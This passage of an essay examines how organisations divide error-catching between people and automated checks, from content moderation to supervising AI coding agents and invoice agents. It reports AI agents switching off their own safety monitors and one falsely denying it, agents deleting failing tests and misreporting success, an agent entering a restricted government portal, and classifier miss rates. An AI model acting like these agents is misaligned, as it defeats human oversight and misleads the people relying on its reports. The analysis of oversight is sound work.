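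People outside the company can affect the ranking too. The Oversight Board compared two sexual deepfakes, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. News organisations had reported on the American image, so Meta added it to a bank used to find copies of prohibited pictures. The Indian image had no such coverage, and Meta added it only after the Board asked. A victim who is not famous would be even less likely to benefit from press attention.

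How a post is reviewed can also depend on who wrote it. Meta's cross-check system gives some posts extra review before removal. In *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), Meta defends the system as a safeguard where mistakes are more likely or more serious, as when journalists report from war zones. But posts by users on the cross-check list stay up during the extra review, even if a first check found a violation, and ordinary users' posts are much less likely to reach reviewers who can apply all of Meta's rules. The Oversight Board recommended keeping business considerations out of escalation decisions that affect human rights or the public interest. Meta agreed to implement this only in part.

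Giving people the severe cases therefore makes sense only if someone is also responsible for checking how the company identifies those cases. Specialists could regularly read posts from the lower tiers and reports that Meta did not prioritise. They would find few serious errors for the time they spent, but neither better specialists nor a fairer appeals process would otherwise catch those errors.

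## Responsible for what is flagged or sampled: supervising AI agents

A person who supervises an AI agent has to judge a chain of actions, whereas a content moderator judges one post at a time. Someone gives the agent a goal, and its language model chooses a first action, such as opening a file, running a command or fetching a web page. The software around the model carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished.

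Suppose the housing association asks a coding agent to stop the word "thanks" from closing repair requests. The agent might take 150 actions in an hour as it reads the code, changes a rule, runs tests and reopens the requests that closed by mistake. It might change the wrong rule, which does no harm until somebody installs the new code. It might delete a shared table of tenants' records that seemed to be in the way, which does harm immediately. Or it might remove a failing test and report that all the tests pass.

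The association could supervise the agent in four ways:

| Arrangement | What the person sees | What the person does not see | Who could catch the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Each action that triggers a prompt, before it happens | Actions that earlier settings allow without a prompt | An automated monitor, or whoever reviews the finished code |
| Reviewing what a monitor flags | The flagged actions | Everything the monitor lets through | Whoever tests the monitor and reads a sample of what it passed |
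| Reviewing a random sample | The whole record of a few sessions, afterwards | Nearly all rare events | A monitor that covers every session |
| Reviewing finished work | The result | Most of what the agent did on the way | A monitor that checks actions as they happen |

### Approving each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user's permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 per cent.

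Users' settings are better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. By June 2026 about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let through almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. In those sessions the user is still nominally supervising the agent but is not asked to approve any of its actions.

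Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it was measuring. They refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the commands shown early in a session but about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

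The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer protecting her employer's database might do better. Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the comparison, and it does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Still, only a very large bias could explain the whole gap between 14 and 89 per cent.

The results also show that a person would add little to the automated check. The software let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them, so requiring approval from both would still have let 110 through. If the testers' misses had been independent of the software's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands the software missed were probably harder for people too.

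Users are much more likely to object to a plan, and they reject 39 per cent of those Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably changes of mind unrelated to safety, but users can check a plan against what they want, which they know better than any software does. If a plan proposed reopening every request closed since 2019, the association's developer would see at once that she did not want that, but she might easily miss the same mistake in a line of database code.

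### Letting software choose what a person sees

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, though users can still choose another mode. In auto mode, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. Edits inside the project's folder also go ahead unchecked, because the developer can inspect and undo them later. A classifier checks most other actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's own systems.

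When the software blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, normally without referring the action to a person. The agent then usually finds another way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and prompts the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

Error rates from Anthropic's earlier tests help explain why the company does not send every block to a person. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. At those rates, if a company's agents took 100,000 actions in a month and 20 were dangerous, the classifier would block about 17 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones. A person who reviewed every block would find only about one in 25 justified. If the blocks went back to the agents instead, a false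 alarm would only mean that the agent had to try again. The classifier would miss about three dangerous actions, which would go ahead without a person seeing them first.

The 17 per cent miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier therefore tends to let through errors that the user could easily catch if asked.

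It may also lack information about the user's systems, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges. For example, it might have no information showing that a database with "test" in its name holds real tenants' records. The association may assume that Anthropic has dealt with the problem, as it may assume of the vendor of its repairs software. Customers can write rules describing which systems they trust and which actions to block, so the association should make someone responsible for those rules.

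Anthropic's evidence from real use is encouraging but weaker than the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety software had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

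Anthropic also commissioned a test of attacks that plant instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against an OpenAI model running with that company's own automatic reviewer. This is weak evidence for the value of Anthropic's classifier, because only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off.

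Some monitors alert a person after an action instead of blocking it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI case in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run didn't end until two and a half hours after that. This case would count as a success if OpenAI measured only how quickly someone looked at a flag. The person who reviews flags also needs the authority to stop a run, or to pause it while finding out what happened.

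### When the monitor is off

Automated monitoring creates a new kind of error because the monitoring itself can stop. On 3 October 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

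OpenAI has not established whether the agents followed their instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. The answer matters a great deal for how the company trains its models, but less for deciding who should have noticed, because in either case someone needed to find out that the monitoring was off.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents weakened the monitoring while doing other tasks, so the programmer, though the nearest person, would have been thinking about the task. In the second case, the agent also gave the programmer a false assurance. A competent person with only that information would probably have missed the change, so it would be unfair to hold programmers responsible for catching this kind of error unless they had a separate record to consult.

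The monitor could not catch the error either, just as Uber's safety driver could not be relied on to notice her own inattention. A monitor sends no flags when it is off, but it also sends none when the agent has done nothing wrong. Separate software could compare the list of running agents with the list of monitored agents and alert a named person to any difference. It would have to run where the agents cannot change it. Rein, of METR, which evaluates AI systems, argues more generally that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as critical security systems.

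Anthropic has had gaps of its own. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest assessment of its models' risks, notes that a classifier meant to protect against chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists another disclosure, that in one instance unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

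Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers both monitoring after an action and measures that block one, including reviews of code changes. It concludes that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act on goals their developers did not intend. METR reviewed that part in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

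Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Customers and regulators who have only the public version may therefore trust the monitoring too much.

METR's review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they did not test the monitors. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

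### Reading a random sample

A person can find out what a monitor misses by reading the full record of some sessions chosen at random. If *k* sessions contain a certain error and the person reads a share *s* of all sessions, the chance of finding at least one is roughly:

$$1 - (1 - s)^k$$

This assumes that the reader recognises the error on seeing it.

Sampling works well for fairly common errors. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2 per cent of them. A random sample of 200 such sessions would contain about four of these cases, and would have a less than 2 per cent chance of containing none.

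The same method is nearly useless for rare errors. If four sessions in 100,000 contain a serious error, a person who reads 1,000 of them has only a 4 per cent chance of finding one. Someone who reads random samples can therefore be responsible for estimating how often common errors occur, but not for catching every serious incident.

Anthropic had to run a search of this kind in 2026, after its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January, because the search had left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while collecting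 transcripts to share with METR.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If each incident occupied one transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of including any of them, so there was little alternative to using software.

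Finding the four known incidents again was a useful test of the search, though only for incidents of that kind. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models and might share their blind spots. The first search had a simpler problem. It missed the January incident because the transcript was not on the list, and a random sample drawn from the same list would have missed it too. Someone therefore has to be responsible for checking that the list is complete.

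### Reviewing finished work

Reviewing only the result lets agents work for hours without interruption. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, agents work overnight and engineers review the finished code changes in the morning. An engineer can see whether a change does what she wanted, which a monitor may be unable to determine.

But the agent also writes the summary introducing its work. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests to a new format, but it had deleted one that it could not convert. A reviewer could have found the deletion by comparing the old and new code, but not by reading only the summary, which showed a tick beside the task.

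Overseers may become unable to read everything that AI agents produce. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* warns that models might one day produce millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand. The programmer in Romanchuk and Bondar's example would then have no better option than to approve code because it passed the automated tests.

The result may also not show any of the harm the agent did while producing it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered restricted parts of an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files.

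OpenAI said the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it also wrote files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining this when Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) appeared in late September. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had found evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

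Someone reading the finished research would have had little reason to suspect any of this, because a table of healthcare costs looks the same whether or not the agent was allowed to open the files behind it. The error was visible only in the agent's actions and the portal's records, so OpenAI was much better placed to catch it than the reader was. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, could in principle have noticed the access too, but it seems to have learned of the breach from OpenAI.

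OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Albanese complained the company took too long. Such a delay can include time spent noticing a breach and deciding whether to report it, and a better monitor would shorten only the time spent noticing. A company whose agents use other people's systems also needs someone responsible for telling those people by a set deadline when something goes wrong.

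Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that reveal delays on the Australian side too. The public heard about the breach on 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI's notification.

### Can models judge research?

Reviewers can at least run finished code. Some of the work agents now do, such as proposing research, is harder to check. If models could judge proposals as well as experts do, organisations could let models review far more of this work.

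Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this with AI safety research proposals that a model had written. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers clearly preferred one and were highly confident in their scores. A model must pick the preferred proposal, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

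The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60 per cent, and human researchers an estimated 77 per cent. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even the best result is only weak evidence of skill. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. A model that is good at other agent work may therefore not be good at judging research proposals.

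This conclusion warrants caution. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement with researchers rather than whether the research would have succeeded, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks when it disagreed with them.

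Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight fixed problems in AI development. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar difference in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

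An organisation could let models look for weaknesses in an experiment's design while people decide whether the experiment is worth doing. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes a similar division, in which AI takes the tasks with an easily verified numerical score and people choose what to measure. Somebody still has to check that a better score means better research.

### Which errors to hand over

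The best argument for assigning a type of error to an automated monitor is that the person now responsible for catching it often isn't checking. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were responding to constant prompts by bypassing the permission checks altogether. For such a team, the monitor replaces almost no oversight, so even a miss rate of 17 per cent is a large improvement. A monitor can also block an action before it does harm, and in Anthropic's experiment the monitor's performance did not decline as sessions grew longer.

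Anthropic concedes that a careful person might still do better. A fault in a widely used monitor can also affect every session until somebody finds it, whereas one developer's lapse affects one session. Moving a class to a monitor still leaves a person to test the monitor, and that person needs time and access.

Monitors are best suited to errors that someone can describe in advance and test with known examples. The association could block any command that deletes tenants' records or sends them to an outside address, then test the block by trying such commands on copies of the data. It should be slower to rely on monitors for errors that depend on what a user meant or whether a result is worth having, because the classifier's misses and the TASTE results both suggest that models are still unreliable at judging these.

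Anthropic advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. Sending people fewer prompts may not be enough for this review to work, since even early in a session testers refused only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands. Reviewing plans seems more promising, given the 39 per cent rejection rate for plans. Before the agent starts, the association's developer could approve a short plan that states which records it will change and whether she can undo the changes. The monitor would then block anything outside that plan until she approved it.

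## How to divide error classes so that each has an owner

Engineers divided jobs between people and machines long before AI agents existed. They began by listing what each does well. Some later methods examine how a whole organisation controls a process, which makes them more useful for finding errors that nobody is responsible for catching.

### Comparing people with machines

In the early 1950s ten American psychologists, led by Paul Fitts, planned a programme of research on air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) listed six abilities in which people did better than the machines of the day and five in which machines did better. People were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from examples to a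 general rule, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly and with controlled force, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, making deductions and calculations, and doing many things at once.

The simplest way to use the list is to give each job to either software or a person, whichever does it better. A company that pays invoices would have software look for duplicates, because comparing invoice numbers is routine, and have a person judge whether an unusual purchase was reasonable.

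Fitts and colleagues urged "great caution" in assuming that a person could monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down, because nobody can make good decisions in an emergency without having followed the traffic just before it. They suggested that machines should monitor people instead. Equipment could, for example, prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace. Railways already had people keep the traffic moving and relied mainly on automatic machines to prevent collisions.

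They also proposed that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should make the decision. A pilot knows how much fuel is left and whether ice is forming, while a controller on the ground knows about traffic over a wide area. This principle is more useful than the list for deciding who should own an error class. Software may be better than most people at spotting unusual purchases, but a hotel manager knows whether an order of 300 bottles of champagne was for a wedding.

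The list is still influential. De Winter and Dodou (2011) report in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found it was still the most widely used technique of its kind. Critics have objected that it ignores fatigue, motivation, cost, and jobs that neither people nor machines do well. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that making such a list had been "trivial and somewhat misleading".

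De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory because it is simple and describes fairly well which jobs engineers have automated. They accept that such a theory explains past decisions and is not meant to guide new ones. This seriously limits its use for choosing an owner, since some past decisions were bad. Uber's test cars fitted the list quite well, with software doing the routine driving and a person there to improvise.

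If engineers can describe a job exactly, they can usually build a machine to do it, so people end up with the jobs that engineers could not describe. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions as the "classic" approach, and discusses how automation can add to the problems with human operators instead of removing them. An overseer made responsible for whatever errors are left over may have no particular ability to catch them.

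### Does automation divide a task or change it?

Later researchers replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. An invoice system might automatically read every document and compare it with the order, recommend whether to pay, and leave the payment to a clerk.

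Distinguishing between noticing an error and stopping it helps with ownership. A company that says "software handles duplicates" may mean that the software blocks the second payment, or only that it puts a warning on a screen. If it only warns, the company still needs someone to act on the warning.

The model is less helpful for deciding which tasks to give to people and which to machines. According to *To automate or not to automate* (2023), classifications of this type were largely descriptive and did not explain how or why to make that choice. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with the researcher David Kaber that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

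Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a more radical objection in 2002. They argued that people and computers do not have fixed strengths and weaknesses, because automating part of a job changes what the person doing the rest can do. They recommended that designers stop asking who does what and instead try to make automated systems good "team players".

Suppose an accounts clerk types in invoices by hand and has caught several forgeries because the letterhead looked wrong. Her employer then introduces software that reads the invoices and shows her only the supplier, amount and account number. Officially, the software replaces only her typing, but she also no longer sees the letterheads. If the company measured how many forgeries she caught before the change, it can no longer rely on that figure to predict how many she will catch.

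Parasuraman and colleagues had already acknowledged that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it. De Winter and Dodou reply to Dekker and Woods that a designer can't decide from ideas about teamwork whether to automate a particular function. This seems right, since even a good team needs to know who will call a supplier about a suspicious invoice. But Dekker and Woods's objection shows that allocating work means predicting how people will perform after a change, so the company has to measure their catch rate again once the new system is running.

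Other critics asked why a task should belong permanently to one side. A company could have clerks check invoices until the queue reaches 100 and then let software take over. This is reasonable if the company writes down the rule for switching and tells the clerks when the switch happens. Otherwise, on a busy day, the clerks may think the software has taken over when it hasn't, and leave invoices unchecked.

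### Finding missing and conflicting responsibilities

Dividing a list of jobs cannot reveal a job that is missing from the list. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of an aircraft whose functions include controlling its path, controlling its energy and providing a suitable environment. An engineer could ask how each function on this list might fail without noticing that none of them gives the crew the information they need. Asking how functions might fail also does not show whether a function is unsafe when it works as designed.

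System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such gaps. It treats safety as a problem of control, in which people and machines give instructions, receive information about the results and adjust what they do. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems among the causes of accidents that STPA can help anticipate. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use the method on real projects.

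The method has four steps. Suppose a hotel chain has an AI agent that reads suppliers' invoices, checks them against orders and pays them. The chain first decides which losses it wants to prevent, such as paying a fraudster. It then diagrams which instructions the agent, the clerks and the bank can give, and what information each receives. Next, it works out when each instruction would be unsafe. Finally, it looks for ways an unsafe instruction could come to be given.

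*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* gives four types of hazardous control action. The table applies them to a clerk's instruction to hold a payment.

| How the instruction goes wrong | Example at the hotel chain | Problem with responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | A fraudster emails new bank details, and the agent updates the supplier's record. The clerk compares the invoice with the record, and they match | Nobody is responsible for confirming changes to the record |
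| Someone gives it when it does harm | A clerk holds a genuine invoice, and the supplier stops delivering food | Nobody is responsible for resolving holds |
| It comes too early or too late | A clerk places a hold at 5 pm, but the agent sent the day's payments at 4 pm | The clerk is responsible for stopping payments but has no time to do it |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The agent releases every hold after three days so that the chain pays its suppliers promptly | The clerk's duty to hold doubtful payments conflicts with the agent's instruction to pay on time |

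The fraudster's email shows why the diagram has to include information as well as instructions. The clerk can hold the payment and is checking for this kind of fraud, but the agent has changed the record she relies on. The three-day rule creates a conflict that the chain could easily miss if it reviewed each job separately, because holding doubtful payments and paying on time are both reasonable.

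STPA also works on organisations, so the chain could include its managers and the agent's vendor in the diagram. But the results depend on which losses the chain lists at the start. If the chain lists only fraud and wrong payments, it will probably not notice that the agent is gradually sending too many orders to one expensive supplier. STPA does not estimate how often a clerk will catch an error.

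### How much to rely on a person

Chemical plants and refineries often depend on an operator to respond to an alarm. Engineers commonly use layer of protection analysis to decide how far they can rely on that response. They estimate how often a dangerous event would occur without safeguards, then how much each independent safeguard reduces the risk.

Safety engineers usually assume, by convention, that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm at least one time in ten. They assume even this much reliability only if the alarm is clear, the operator knows what to do and has enough time to do it, and whatever caused the danger could not also have disabled the alarm. If a tank would otherwise overflow once a year, the operator's response reduces that to once in ten years. A company that can tolerate only one overflow in 1,000 years needs a further hundredfold reduction from other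 safeguards, such as a valve that closes automatically. Engineers normally don't count a second alarm to the same operator as extra protection, because a distracted operator may miss both.

This approach makes it harder for a designer to solve every problem by adding a person. Under these rules, Boeing would have struggled to justify its reliance on pilots to respond within seconds to a fault that MCAS had caused.

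The limit of nine responses in ten is only a convention, and it can be much too high. The paid testers who reviewed Claude Code's permission prompts refused only about 14 per cent of the dangerous commands. An organisation should therefore assume no more than 90 per cent before it has measured anything, and less if the work is repetitive or the errors are rare.

### Writing the division down

Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting oversight. An organisation first describes the task, the AI system and its known failure modes, the people who use it, and the rules they work under. It then records the goals of oversight, the tools overseers use and how those tools can fail, and each overseer's abilities, authority and responsibilities. It also sets out how overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. The organisation repeats the description of oversight for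 each layer that applies (real-time, systemic or compliance).

The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, software transcribes recorded job interviews and scores how well each applicant fits the job. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores.

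A hiring manager decides whether to rely on each score, using a tool that warns of poor audio and transcription errors. A technician compares scores across groups of applicants. Compliance officers assess whether the problems others report concern fairness. Gaube and colleagues say that filling in the template revealed a risk that responsibility would be diffused between two designated overseers, although the completed template lists these three roles.

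The completed template suggests how this could happen. The hiring manager and the technician could both notice that applicants with certain accents get low scores, and each could expect the other to report it. If neither did, the compliance officers would have nothing to assess. Everyone also intervenes at their own discretion, so no particular error rate obliges anyone to act. The hiring manager can ignore a score but cannot stop the system, and is also responsible for filling jobs quickly.

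The air traffic control case has a similar overlap. Controllers are responsible for preventing incidents within their own sector and at its boundary with the next one, while supervisors look for conflicts across different airspaces. Two controllers and a supervisor could therefore all be responsible for catching a conflict between two aircraft near a boundary. The overlap may provide a useful second check, but the template lists unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as a way oversight could fail.

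The template's main weakness is that it doesn't require the organisation to match failure modes to overseers' responsibilities, which it records separately. In the hiring case, an unusual but excellent applicant might get a low score even with perfect audio. The audio warning would not appear, and a comparison of groups might show nothing. The hiring manager has a general duty to assess whether each score is adequate, but has no tool that would reveal this error.

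The instructions also allow an organisation to concentrate on the layers it can influence. This keeps the work manageable, but a vendor and its customer could each complete the template properly and still leave the same error for the other to catch. A simple remedy is to add a table with one row for each error class, which the vendor and customer fill in together.

### A worked example

Suppose the hotel chain's agent handles 10,000 invoices a month and also places repeat orders with approved suppliers. The chain identifies five classes of error:

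| Error class | Errors a month | Current check | Errors left | Errors left after two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread amounts | 40 | Software compares each amount with the order and catches 90% | 4 | 4 |
| Duplicate invoices | 20 | Software compares invoice numbers and dates and catches 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Altered bank details | 5 | Clerks ring the supplier on a number already on file and catch 80% | 1 | 1 |
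| Forbidden purchases | 10 | Software flags 30%, and clerks catch 90% of those | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| Drift towards one supplier | 10 | None | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 85 | | 23.3 | 11.8 |

Forbidden purchases are things the chain's rules do not allow, such as gift cards. Drift means orders the agent should have placed with a cheaper supplier. Each of these orders looks normal because the supplier is approved and the price is within the limit.

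About 23 errors remain each month, and 17 of them are forbidden purchases or drift. Only three of the ten forbidden purchases reach a clerk, so training the clerks to catch every flagged one would remove 0.3 errors a month.

The last column shows the effect of two changes. The chain adjusts the software so that it flags 80 per cent of forbidden purchases. The chain also makes a purchasing manager responsible for drift. Every week, before the orders go out, she compares prices and each supplier's share of orders, and catches 70 per cent of the orders that should go elsewhere. The number of remaining errors falls by half, to about 12.

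The extra flags may make the clerks less careful. Suppose the software used to flag 60 invoices a month, of which three were forbidden purchases, and now flags 400, of which eight are. The clerks have nearly seven times as much to read, and a smaller share of it is wrong. If they used to catch 90 per cent of the flagged forbidden purchases, their catch rate would have to fall below 34 per cent before they caught fewer than before. That is a wide margin, but the chain should still measure the new catch rate.

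An error count also leaves out how much each error costs. If each altered bank detail costs £20,000 and every other error costs £300, altered bank details account for most of the money lost, even though most of the remaining errors are drift and forbidden purchases. The two changes would save about £3,450 a month, while raising the clerks' catch rate for altered bank details from 80 to 90 per cent would save £10,000. The chain might raise it by refusing to pay into a new account until a clerk has spoken to the supplier.

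The head of accounts might be responsible for the duplicate check. They would find out whether it still works after an update and decide whether missing one duplicate a month is acceptable.

### Testing the division

The hotel chain would find these figures hard to obtain. Under the original arrangement, its records would show about 62 caught errors a month, including 36 misread amounts, fewer than three forbidden purchases and no drift. A manager who relied on those records would spend money on reading amounts more accurately, because the records omit the errors nobody catches.

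The chain can measure catch rates by planting errors. It could send in 50 false requests to change bank details over a year, using its own accounts so that no money is lost. If the clerks catch 40 of them, their true catch rate is probably between 67 and 89 per cent. The chain learns much less from five real attempts a month, particularly as it may discover a miss only when the real supplier complains about not being paid.

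The test's result depends on where the chain plants the errors. If it puts 50 forbidden purchases straight into the clerks' queue, they will catch about 45, and the check will seem excellent. If it sends the same 50 in as ordinary invoices under the original arrangement, the software will flag about 15, and the clerks will catch 13 or 14 of those. The chain needs the first result to measure the clerks and the second to measure the whole process.

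Planted errors make errors seem more common than they are, so clerks may be more alert during a test than usual. Clerks should know that tests take place, but not which invoices are tests. The chain should also count the clerks' false alarms. To test whether the purchasing manager notices drift, it could show them an altered copy of old purchasing records.

Planting errors tests only the classes the chain has thought of and can imitate. To find others, someone has to read invoices the software did not flag. A random sample of 200 a month would have only about a 13 per cent chance of including one of the seven unflagged forbidden purchases. The chain could do better by looking where they are likely to be. If five of the seven are among 500 invoices from new suppliers or with vague descriptions, reading 200 of those would have more than a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the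 chain should still choose some invoices entirely at random, because a targeted search can miss forbidden purchases if the chain guesses wrong about where to look.

The chain also needs an owner for failures that are not on the list. If a clerk notices that the agent has promised a supplier early payment without authority, she needs to know whom to tell. That person should be able to pause the agent, find out how often the failure has occurred, and either give the new error class an owner or ask someone who has the authority to accept the risk to do so.

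People outside the organisation can help catch failures. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University described how users investigate and report harms that formal audits of algorithms miss. Suppliers and hotel managers could do the same for the invoice agent. But a supplier is much more likely to report an underpayment than a double payment, so the owner of unlisted failures should not rely on complaints alone.

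The chain should also review the list whenever it removes a role or a check. Suppose it makes the two improvements and then removes the clerks who ring suppliers and read flagged invoices. All five altered bank details and all ten forbidden purchases would then get through each month. The total would rise from about 12 to 23, roughly where it started, but it would include four more altered bank details, at a cost of £80,000 a month.

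The review should cover what people do as well as what their job descriptions say, since a role can include informal checks, like those made by the second person in Uber's test cars. Before removing the clerks, the hotel chain could spend a week recording every problem they raise, including those outside their official duties. It should then assign each problem to a new owner or have an authorized person accept the risk.

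### Objections to explicit lists

An organisation needs both a list of known errors and an owner for failures that are not on it. No list is ever complete, and an incomplete one can do harm, since people often miss things they are not looking for. But an organisation without a list has the same unknown errors and is also likely to overlook some of the known ones.

It can also estimate roughly how many errors are missing, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Two teams list possible errors without consulting each other. If one team lists 20, the other lists 15 and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 12, or 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two are missing. A smaller overlap would suggest that more are missing. However, a large overlap doesn't show that the lists are nearly complete, because the method assumes that the teams think independently.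 Both will probably think of the obvious errors and overlook the same obscure ones, so the true number missing is likely to be higher than the estimate.

Another objection is that explicit lists help organisations shift blame. A manager could write a clerk's name beside "fraud" and blame the clerk for the next loss. This would make the clerk a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

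The danger is greatest when the list contains only names. The list can protect owners if it also records what information and powers they have and how many errors the organisation expects them to miss. A chain that has written down that its clerks will miss about one altered bank detail a month can hardly treat the next miss as misconduct. Owners should also be able to refuse a class of error they have no means of catching. The protection depends on the managers who keep the list, and some may prefer not to write down a known risk they have done nothing to reduce.

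People may also use a list as an excuse to ignore errors that belong to someone else. To prevent this, the organisation can require only the owner of an error class to look for those errors, but require everyone to report any error they notice. Only the purchasing manager has to look for drift, but a clerk who happens to notice that every order for towels goes to the same company should have to tell her. Reporting something already noticed takes little attention, so people still benefit from having fewer errors to look for.

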